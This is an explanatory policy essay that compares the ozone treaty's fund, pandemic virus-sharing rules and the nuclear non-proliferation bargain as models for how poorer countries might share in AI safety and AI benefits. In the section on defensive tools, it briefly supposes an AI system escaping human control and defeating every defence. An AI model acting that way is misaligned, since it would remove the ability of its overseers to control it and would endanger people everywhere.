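In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries promised the fund $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. Both had joined by 1992.

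The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the banned chemical. If a refrigerator factory in India needs $3 million of new equipment to switch coolants, and the switch saves it $500,000 in running costs over the period the fund considers, it could receive a grant of $2.5 million. The fund would not pay for the rest of the factory or for a general development programme, so each side knows what the money is for.

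Poorer countries have power over the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee and other countries hold the rest. Decisions put to a vote need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. Rich countries contribute according to the scale they use for the UN budget, so no government has to choose a figure and defend it at home. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, more than donors had pledged in total to the loss and damage fund by May 2026.

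Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the UN, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the protocol reduces warming too, by an estimated 0.5 to 1°C by mid-century in the same assessment, compared with a world in which CFC use had kept growing.

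The Montreal Protocol has had problems. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the planet, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce those too. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again within a few years.

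### Why ozone was easier

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them would require millions of businesses and billions of households to change what they do.

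When governments agreed to the treaty in 1987, substitutes were available for many uses but not all, and its deadlines gave companies a reason to develop the rest. People did not have to give up refrigeration in the meantime, and the cost was modest.

Rich countries were also protecting themselves. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars and bring it benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits looked enormous because light-skinned people are at the greatest risk of skin cancer and the official method put a high dollar value on each American death. The same method had made climate damage in poor countries look small.

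Rich countries also protected themselves by paying poorer countries to stop using CFCs. If China and India had filled hundreds of millions of homes with CFC refrigerators, they would have cancelled much of what rich countries had achieved. The Montreal Protocol added pressure by barring members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. When climate change floods a village in Nepal, neither self-protection nor the threat of trade restrictions gives donors a reason to pay, so the village has to rely on their sense of justice.

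### Which of these features AI shares

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the hazard | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Safe substitute | Available or close for most uses | Available for much energy use, but slow to spread | None that researchers agree on |
| Cost to producers | A small part of their business | The whole business of oil and coal companies | Most of the business of several leading developers |
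| Measuring the hazard | Samples of air | Temperature and samples of air | Tests of models, with no common scale |
| A delay for poorer countries | Tolerable for ten years | Tolerable, but less so as their emissions grow | Harmless for most uses, possibly not for the most powerful models |

The best reason to hope that AI policy will succeed as ozone policy did is that only a small number of companies develop frontier models. A few governments could regulate most of these companies without changing how billions of people live. But unlike CFCs, a published AI model can be copied by anyone with suitable computers, so the number of developers matters less after a model's release.

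A more serious difference is that frontier AI has no safe substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and a chemist can test whether the coolant destroys ozone. A substitute for frontier AI would have to do most of the same work safely, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a highly capable system will stay under control. A binding deadline might encourage companies to find better safety methods, as it encouraged chemical companies to find new coolants. Until they did, the only certain way to comply might be to stop developing frontier AI, which would cost them more than the CFC phase-out cost any producer.

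The ten-year delay is also harder to copy for AI. Each tonne of CFCs does about the same small amount of damage, so a few more years of production in poorer countries could not ruin the treaty. But if one uncontrolled model could cause a global catastrophe, exempting the country that built it would be dangerous even if that country had hardly any other AI industry. Few poorer countries could build such a model soon, so a rule could give their hospitals, schools and small developers plenty of time to comply and still apply everywhere to the most powerful systems.

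Most poorer countries have less bargaining power over AI than China and India had over CFCs, because they cannot threaten to produce much of the hazard themselves. India and a few others with large data centres are the most likely exceptions. If the proposed UN fund for AI capacity relied on voluntary contributions for a broad purpose, it would resemble the loss and damage fund more than the Multilateral Fund.

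A narrower purpose might attract steadier money. Suppose an agreement required every country to report serious AI incidents and repair flaws in widely used software, and a fund paid poorer countries the extra cost of doing so. A bank in Frankfurt might run the same software as one in Accra, so Germany would benefit from the repair in Ghana and have a reason to pay every year. The arrangement would do much less for a port in Zambia that needs a paper backup of its records, because that backup would not make anyone in Frankfurt safer. Zambia would probably have to ask for that money as Nepal did.

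## How pandemic rules weighed rich and poor countries' risks

In late 2006, people in Indonesia were dying of H5N1 bird flu, and richer countries urgently wanted samples of the virus to track how it was changing and to develop vaccines. This gave Indonesia something to trade, unlike the countries that ask for climate money. It stopped sending samples and demanded better access to vaccines in exchange for resuming.

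### Indonesia's refusal

For about half a century, countries had sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). No treaty required this, and nobody paid for the samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's refusal to keep sharing samples to the news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged that there had been patent applications on modified versions of shared viruses, without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe) adds that companies offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which officials said a country of more than 220 million people could not afford.

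The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients in 2005 and found that rich countries without a single human case were stockpiling it, though Australia and Thailand shared theirs. She expected the same scramble for vaccines, and forecasts supported her. According to a 2009 estimate, the world could produce 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic and would need four years to meet demand.

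Fear of the virus made the samples valuable. British officials called bird flu as serious a threat as terrorism, and in 2007 WHO called it "the most feared security threat". Supari later wrote that she was happy to learn the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, because that meant "bargaining power!" In February 2007 WHO offered her a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She declined because she wanted every country that shared a virus to have a right to the benefits, and did not want to depend on charity.

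The United States rejected any formal link between samples and vaccines. Its health secretary, Mike Leavitt, wrote that "world health should not be the subject of barter" and predicted that the demands would never end.

*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, a critique from the time, called the refusal "potentially dangerous for global public health". It was also dangerous for Indonesians, who would have been among the first to need a vaccine that matched the local strain if a pandemic had started in Indonesia in 2007.

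Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over the genetic resources on their territory. Fidler objected that the convention protects plants and animals that countries want to conserve, whereas everyone wants to get rid of H5N1. The United States relied on WHO's revised health regulations, which oblige countries to share "public health information" but do not expressly mention samples. Fidler thought these arguments might matter less than the fact that Indonesia had the virus and others needed it.

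In 2007 a WHO official, David Heymann, conceded part of Indonesia's complaint. According to UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*, he said the virus-sharing rules dated from seasonal flu vaccine, which sold mainly in developed countries. The accord between Indonesia and the UN did not hold. WHO's members passed a resolution in May calling for a vaccine stockpile and fairer rules, and Indonesia sent a few samples in September, but the dispute went on for years. Although many developing countries supported Indonesia, Elbe found that none formally stopped sharing samples.

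### The influenza framework of 2011

In 2011 WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which created the link between samples and benefits that Leavitt had rejected three years earlier. Under the framework, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and companies that use them give something back in two ways.

A company that receives virus material signs a supply contract with WHO. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, these contracts are legally binding and, for vaccines and antiviral drugs, specify a percentage of future production. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network also pay a yearly cash contribution towards preparing countries for a pandemic and responding to one. The contracts bind companies even though the framework itself is only a resolution, without the force of a treaty.

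By its fifteenth anniversary, the framework had raised $350 million, supported 86 countries and produced more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made 2.5 billion doses in the first year, the figure in the 2009 estimate, the contracts would cover 275 million. At two doses per person, that would be enough for about 138 million people, roughly half of Indonesia's population today.

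The money is also modest, at about $270,000 per country a year if spread evenly over 15 years and 86 countries. That might pay for laboratory staff and equipment but not for a health system. Still, companies pay because they use the network, so WHO, unlike the loss and damage fund, does not have to rely on donors' generosity each year.

No influenza pandemic has yet tested the contracts. Manufacturers can't make the vaccine until scientists know which strain to use, so WHO has promises of future doses rather than a stockpile. A government that wanted the first doses for its own citizens might stop a factory in its country from exporting them.

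### COVID-19

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* states that it does not apply to pathogens other than influenza, so it was no help with COVID-19. No country could bargain with a sample of the new coronavirus for long either, because Chinese scientists posted its genetic sequence online in January 2020. Companies could start designing vaccines from the sequence without signing a contract or promising anyone a dose.

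Poorer countries depended heavily on COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. A chapter from the US National Academies' *Influenza Vaccine Access and Financing* describes a vaccine shortage and a "vastly inequitable distribution" of the available doses. A paper for an independent panel on the pandemic urged rich countries to give COVAX 1 billion doses by September 2021 and another billion by mid-2022. Those 2 billion doses would have been enough to give two each to a billion people, about an eighth of humanity. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked manufacturers to offer new vaccines to COVAX first or commit half their doses to it.

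Nobody had to comply with these appeals, which left poorer countries wary. In the talks on a pandemic treaty, they worried that they would hand over pathogens and data and then be cut off from the resulting vaccines, as had happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its text (WHO, 2025) extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. The target is 20 percent, with at least half of that donated and the rest offered at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

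| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What countries share | Influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic | Samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential |
| Vaccines for WHO to distribute | About 11 percent of future production, under contracts already signed | A target of 20 percent, at least half of it free |
| Money from companies | $350 million so far | Yearly payments, with no amount in the agreement |
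| Position in late 2026 | In operation | Not yet open for signature |

Giving WHO a fifth of production would still leave a large gap. If countries with one-third of the world's people bought the other 80 percent, and everyone else got only WHO's share, the first group would have eight times as many doses per person. In practice, some poorer countries, such as India, make a lot of vaccine themselves. Timing may matter more than the total. If WHO received a fifth of each week's production from the start, nurses and elderly people in poorer countries would not have to wait until richer countries had vaccinated healthy young adults.

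The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, took no part in the final talks after President Trump announced that it would leave WHO. The BBC reported that the agreement will not bind the country.

No country can sign the pandemic agreement yet, because it opens for signature only after WHO's members adopt an annex on how countries will share pathogens and benefits. Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but gave themselves another year. Negotiators met again from 2 to 13 November and still aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

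*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models for sharing pathogen samples and data. If a laboratory in Senegal found a new virus, the Africa Group's model would let Senegal or a regional institution keep control of the sample and the raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early on. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several kinds of access. Both models include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries warn that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

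The Africa Group fears the opposite failure. At the November meeting, Algeria said on the group's behalf that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, the same point Supari had made nearly twenty years earlier.

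The bargain may rest on weaker leverage than these countries hope. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that the virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it easily and no longer needed to negotiate with Brazil. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that manufacturers can often find another source and that tracking who used which genetic sequence may be impractical. He proposes that governments enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise a product for sale.

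Pakistan's delegate answered the first of these points in November, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and with a record of where it came from. This is a fair reply for the first weeks of an outbreak, when speed matters most, but it becomes weaker as the virus spreads. Love's alternative needs large markets to work, because a small country that refused to authorise a vaccine would mainly hurt its own patients. Most large markets are in countries that already get enough vaccine.

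### Whose health security

The dispute over samples is part of an older complaint about "global health security", the effort to stop infectious diseases from spreading across borders. Critics say it protects rich countries from imported outbreaks and neglects the diseases that kill people in poorer countries every year. When Indonesia was withholding its samples in 2007, there had been fewer than 300 confirmed human cases of H5N1. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill nearly 2 million people a year, most of them in poorer countries.

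Some people who work in global health security share the complaint. For *Four moral models of global health security*, Butcher, Kingori and Parker (2026) interviewed 38 professionals, 28 of them employed in high-income countries. All of them counted Ebola and COVID-19 as health security problems, but they disagreed about malaria, and two said it was not a health security problem but should be. An emergency planner in East Africa compared HIV to a skirmish with a neighbour and health security to a surprise attack. A leader of a European charity said that people outside the rich world often see the agenda as "actually about protecting people in rich countries".

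Preparing for pandemics can be justified without any special concern for the rich. At the current rate, malaria and tuberculosis kill nearly 20 million people in a decade, and a pandemic worse than COVID-19 could kill far more. But pandemics are rare and uncertain, while next year's malaria deaths are nearly certain, and bed nets would prevent some of them. The choice between preventing extinction from AI and preventing frequent, moderate disasters is much the same.

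Defenders of health security also say that fear raises money that compassion does not. Governments pledged $2.7 billion to prepare for bird flu, and more than 140 countries wrote pandemic plans. Some of the money strengthened services that people use every day. In comments WHO published for the influenza framework's anniversary, an Egyptian official said the framework's support had helped the country's drug regulator reach a high international standard for vaccines and medicines. A Bolivian official described better diagnosis and staff training across the national laboratory network. Recipients have little reason to criticise a funder in its own publication, but it is plausible that pandemic funding improves other services, because a technician who can identify a new influenza virus can learn to test for other infections.

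However, surveillance serves both rich and poor countries only up to a point. A laboratory can detect tuberculosis, but patients also need months of drugs, and a donor mainly afraid of imported influenza has no selfish reason to pay for those drugs. An AI warning network could develop the same flaw. If Ghana were expected to report every attack by AI agents but got no help with ordinary mobile money fraud, Ghanaians might reasonably doubt that the network was meant to protect them.

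### What poorer countries could trade over AI

Three qualities made Indonesia's samples useful for bargaining. Richer countries needed them for their own safety, few other places could supply them, and the government could stop sending them with little immediate harm to Indonesia. Poorer countries have several things that matter to AI companies or richer governments, but most of these things lack at least one of the three qualities.

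| What a country could withhold or offer | Who might want it | Why the leverage may be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Records of attacks that used AI | Anyone the attackers might target next | Attackers soon strike elsewhere, and foreign security companies may already have the records |
| Text, speech and safety tests in local languages | Developers who want customers there | Speakers of those languages lose most if models work badly for them |
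| Minerals such as cobalt | Makers of batteries and computer equipment | Few countries have enough, and they need the income |
| Permission to sell AI services | AI companies | Small markets are worth little, and people can reach foreign services online |
| Votes and consent to inspections | Governments that want worldwide safety rules | UN votes do not bind companies, and few poorer countries have large data centres |

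Records of attacks are the closest equivalent to virus samples. Suppose AI agents break into a bank in Accra using a new method. For a few days, the bank's records might be the best evidence of how the method works, and banks in Frankfurt and New York would want them. Ghana could agree in advance to share such records within hours in return for early repairs and help with recovery. But refusing to share them during an attack would also endanger banks in Togo and Nigeria, and the records would lose their value once the attackers tried the same method in Europe. An American company that supplied the bank's security software might also have a copy. Supari similarly suspected a US Navy laboratory in Indonesia of letting virus samples out of the country.

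Countries would have more bargaining power if they combined their markets. A government decides what its ministries, hospitals and schools buy, even though it cannot easily stop its citizens from using a foreign chatbot. If the members of the African Union agreed to buy AI services only from companies that reported serious incidents and repaired flaws for all their customers, a developer would have a commercial reason to accept. But it would be hard to keep 55 governments in the agreement when any of them could get a discount by leaving. Many countries supported Indonesia when it refused to share virus samples, but none joined the refusal.

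Fear of extreme AI could also give some developing countries more leverage, though it might not help the poorest. Elbe argues that treating H5N1 as an existential threat helped turn virus samples into a bargaining chip. Similarly, if richer governments came to believe that a dangerous model trained anywhere could kill everyone, they would need cooperation from every country able to host a large data centre. India could ask for a lot in return for inspections, but Malawi could ask for much less because it has little to inspect.

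### Whether defensive tools could play the part of vaccines

A bargain must also offer something worth receiving. For AI, this might be early warnings, software fixes or access to models that find security flaws. In some ways these are easier to share than vaccines. A software fix can protect hospitals in both Jakarta and Sydney, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a vaccine dose given to a nurse in one city is not available to a nurse in the other.

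Developers may restrict a model that finds security flaws even when there is no shortage, because attackers could use it too. Running such a model also takes computing power, which can run short in an emergency. An AI agreement could copy the Pandemic Agreement by requiring developers to reserve a fifth of the computing power that runs their defensive models for hospitals, banks and utilities in poorer countries during a major attack. Those institutions would still need engineers to install the software fixes, just as a country that receives vaccines needs refrigerators and nurses.

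Warnings are the cheapest kind of help to promise. The developers and governments that agreed in November 2026 to alert one another to serious AI incidents could include poorer countries for very little money. But a warning doesn't protect people by itself the way a vaccine does, and Ghana's banks were attacked even though they had received several warnings.

None of these tools would do much against an AI system that escaped human control and could defeat every defence. A poorer country worried about that would have to bargain over how companies build and test their models. The influenza framework offers no precedent for this, because it shares out protection against a virus that nobody deliberately made.

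## How nuclear policy treated countries without the weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a war between some of them could starve people on continents where no bomb fell. Governments created this danger deliberately, which makes it a closer precedent for frontier AI than influenza is. To protect themselves, countries without the weapons began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, a bargain with the countries that had them. Many were disappointed with the results and in 2017 wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

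### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they use nuclear material only for civilian purposes.

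Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Neither article specifies a sum, a quantity or a deadline.

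Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons gave up more if they were capable of building them. Sweden and West Germany could probably have made a bomb within a few years, but most of the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia could not. These newly independent countries still benefited, because their neighbours made the same promise.

### How each promise has fared

The promise not to acquire the weapons has held up best. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on this point impressive by historical standards. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

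Access to civilian technology has been more uneven. The IAEA helps well over 100 countries use nuclear techniques to treat cancer, control insect pests and breed better crops, but the main fund for this work relies on voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year, less than €1 million per country. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, though cost explains this at least as well as any broken promise.

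Suppliers also became more cautious after 1974, when India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed a group to agree on what they would sell. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual restrictions, so India gained much of the trade that other countries had given up weapons to get, even though it had refused the bargain.

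Disarmament has disappointed countries without nuclear weapons most. The world's stock of warheads fell from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, but the United States and Russia negotiated most of the cuts with each other. Their last agreement limiting long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Chatham House notes that this leaves the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, while China's is growing quickly.

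### The review conference of 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years. On 22 May 2026, a review conference ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection.

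The dispute exposed a weakness in Article IV. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so other countries rely on inspectors to tell the difference. Many governments thought Iran had broken its inspection agreement, but Iran could answer that accepting inspections had not protected it from attack by two nuclear-armed states.

Even if the conference had reached consensus, it would have produced little on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including language on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not give the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons. Negotiators also removed a reference to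 keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which is relevant to any army that uses AI.

Earlier drafts would have required the five to report on their progress in open discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the final draft required them to report only in the next cycle, and in a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded campaigners and international organisations. He found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the text.

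The legal obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in force. But the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the treaty's five nuclear-armed states that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of it if the five neglected their own. The problem is partly one of timing, because countries without the weapons gave up the option of building them when they joined, while the armed states could put off disarmament indefinitely.

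### Famine far from the fighting

In a study ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most would die of hunger. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight around the world for years. The researchers used models of how crops and fisheries would respond to the resulting weather to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

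A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons. The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war among the major powers.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of humanity without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4 percent |
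| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14 percent |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21 percent |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31 percent |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37 percent |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80 percent |

The shares use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, as the model does. On these figures, a war between two countries could pass both the 10 percent and the 25 percent thresholds for a global catastrophe. With nuclear war, unlike most of the AI dangers discussed so far, the global worst case and the losses of poorer countries are largely the same event.

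The cold would do the most damage in the north. With 27 million tonnes of soot, and with people eating half the grain now fed to animals, Russia would have about 81 percent less food than in 2010 and China 60 percent less. India and Pakistan would lose no food to the cold, although the bombs would have wrecked much of both countries.

Many countries in Africa and the Middle East would go hungry mainly because they import food. The model assumes that exporters keep what they grow, so all international food trade stops. In the smallest war, people would eat animal feed, so the world would have about 13 percent more food than in 2010, but 255 million people would still starve. Those deaths depend on how people share food. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes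 of soot.

### How far to trust the famine estimates

Some of the wars look too large. India and Pakistan have about 350 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row, and many probably have yields below 100 kilotons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review the US Congress requested, says countries at war would more plausibly use about half their arsenals. It suggests that future studies assume 150 warheads for a regional war and 2,000 for a large one. If the 150 were small and fell on cities, the result would be between those in the first two rows.

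Researchers also disagree about the amount of soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a rival team, Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. The National Academies' committee found large uncertainties about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosion to the harvest. The committee ran no models of its own, so it offers no alternative death toll.

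The assumption that trade stops probably makes the estimated death toll too high. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites research in which many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, could be avoided if trade continued and farmers adapted quickly. People might move crops to warmer regions or grow seaweed, for example. But the article also notes that bombed countries would produce far less fertiliser and pesticide, a loss Xia and colleagues left out.

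When food prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people, even though harvests had not collapsed. Governments are unlikely to be more generous in a nuclear winter, when food would be scarcer. Researchers in New Zealand have calculated, in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, how the country could feed itself without trade. Egypt imports around half its wheat and could not do the same.

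The figure of 2 billion is therefore uncertain, and a regional war might cause far fewer deaths. But nobody has shown that the danger to bystanders is small, and even in the lowest row, nearly ten times as many people starve as die from the bombs.

### From evidence to a ban

Countries without the weapons used such evidence to argue that every government had a reason to take part in discussions of nuclear weapons, because a war could ruin harvests everywhere. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Until then, diplomats had mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a matter of balance between the countries that owned them. At the conferences, doctors presented earlier versions of the famine research, and the Red Cross said that no organisation could give adequate help after an attack on a city.

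In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its members from making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty talks, as did nearly all the allies the United States has promised to defend. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and north Asia for over 70 years, and that a ban offered no answer to North Korea. This is a serious argument about whether the weapons prevent war, but it leaves unexplained why people in Chad should bear the risk that deterrence fails.

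No armed state has dismantled a warhead because of the ban. The ban may have achieved more in practice by requiring its members to help people harmed by past nuclear use and testing. Britain and the United States tested nuclear bombs at islands that now belong to Kiribati, one of the small states on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile countries.

The ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, where the UN secretary-general urged more countries to ratify the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Members agreed to help communities harmed by testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The states that tested the bombs are outside the treaty and have no obligation to pay into the fund, so the money would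 have to come from countries that did no harm. Contributions would be voluntary, as they are for the climate fund for loss and damage. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines how members might set up the fund.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

The same countries have also pressed for better evidence. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which Ireland and New Zealand had proposed for a group of 48 countries, according to Princeton Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*. The UN's last broad study of the subject dates from 1988. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, says 144 countries, including China, voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

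The UN's nuclear panel has 21 experts, who cover climate, farming, public health and economics as well as radiation, and it will report in 2027. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, quotes the panel's mandate to study the consequences "on a local, regional and planetary scale". The UN's scientific panel on AI would benefit from similar wording, since its first report had no section on how AI could cause a disaster in a poorer country. The nuclear panel cannot make anyone disarm, but it may settle some of the dispute over soot and trade. Poorer countries could then cite findings that would be harder for the armed states to dismiss as campaigning.

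### What a promise of access to AI would have to contain

A rule that let only a few licensed developers build the most powerful AI would resemble the NPT's limit on which countries may have nuclear weapons. The recent calls to control frontier models do not propose a permanent list of who may build them, but strict licensing could produce one. Pakistan has warned against this kind of exclusion. Countries left off the list would want a promise of access in return, and the nuclear bargain shows several problems to avoid in wording it.

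| Weakness in the nuclear bargain | What an AI agreement could say instead |
|---|---|
| "Fullest possible exchange", with no quantities | A fixed amount of computing time each year, and named services such as models that find software flaws |
| Aid from voluntary contributions | Contributions set by a formula, as for the ozone fund |
| Suppliers decide among themselves what to sell | Recipients hold half the votes on who gets access |
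| A supplier can cut off a customer | Reserve computers under international control |
| Disarmament with no deadline or penalty | Dates for delivery, and a penalty for missing them |

The reserve has a nuclear precedent. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that have complied with their inspection agreements but lose their supplier for political reasons. The stock is only enough for about one large reactor. Still, a hospital network that depended on an American model would be safer if a dispute with the US government could not end its access overnight.

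The penalty for breaking a promise to share benefits is the hardest part to design. Countries without nuclear weapons can threaten to leave the NPT, but a world with more nuclear states would be more dangerous for them too. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by allowing companies to train large models only if they deliver the benefits they owe. Suppose three companies may train models above a certain size and must each give 5 percent of their computing time to hospitals, banks and laboratories in poorer countries. A company that fell short could not start its next large training run until it caught up. This penalty would slow the development of dangerous AI instead of spreading it. But the governments where those companies are based would have to enforce the rule against their own industry, and the nuclear states' poor record on disarmament under Article VI of the NPT suggests they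 might not.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons are hard to copy. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, a bomb takes highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and producing that much requires an industrial plant that inspectors or satellites have a fair chance of finding. A finished AI model is only a file, and inspectors can't recall it once a thief or a developer has released it.

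Training a new frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes large data centres full of specialised chips. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After seven years, fewer than 800 chips would be enough, and the university in Accra in the earlier example had 1,000. A treaty that restricted training would have to bring in more and more countries, or lower its threshold until it restricted ordinary research.

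Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power stations use uranium enriched to below 5 percent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent, so a supplier can sell fuel that can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. But an AI model that finds software flaws for defenders can find the same flaws for criminals. Developers can offer the model over the internet and refuse dangerous requests, as a country might export electricity without exporting reactors, but customers then benefit only as long as the developer chooses to provide access.

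The spread of software also changes what poorer countries stand to lose. In 1968 most of them gave up a weapon they did not have and could not build. Today their companies and universities can download capable AI models for free and adapt them to local languages without permission. A strict agreement to prevent dangerous models from spreading would probably restrict publication of the best of these models. Countries such as Ghana and Bangladesh would then be giving up something their people already use, and a vague promise of access would be poor compensation.
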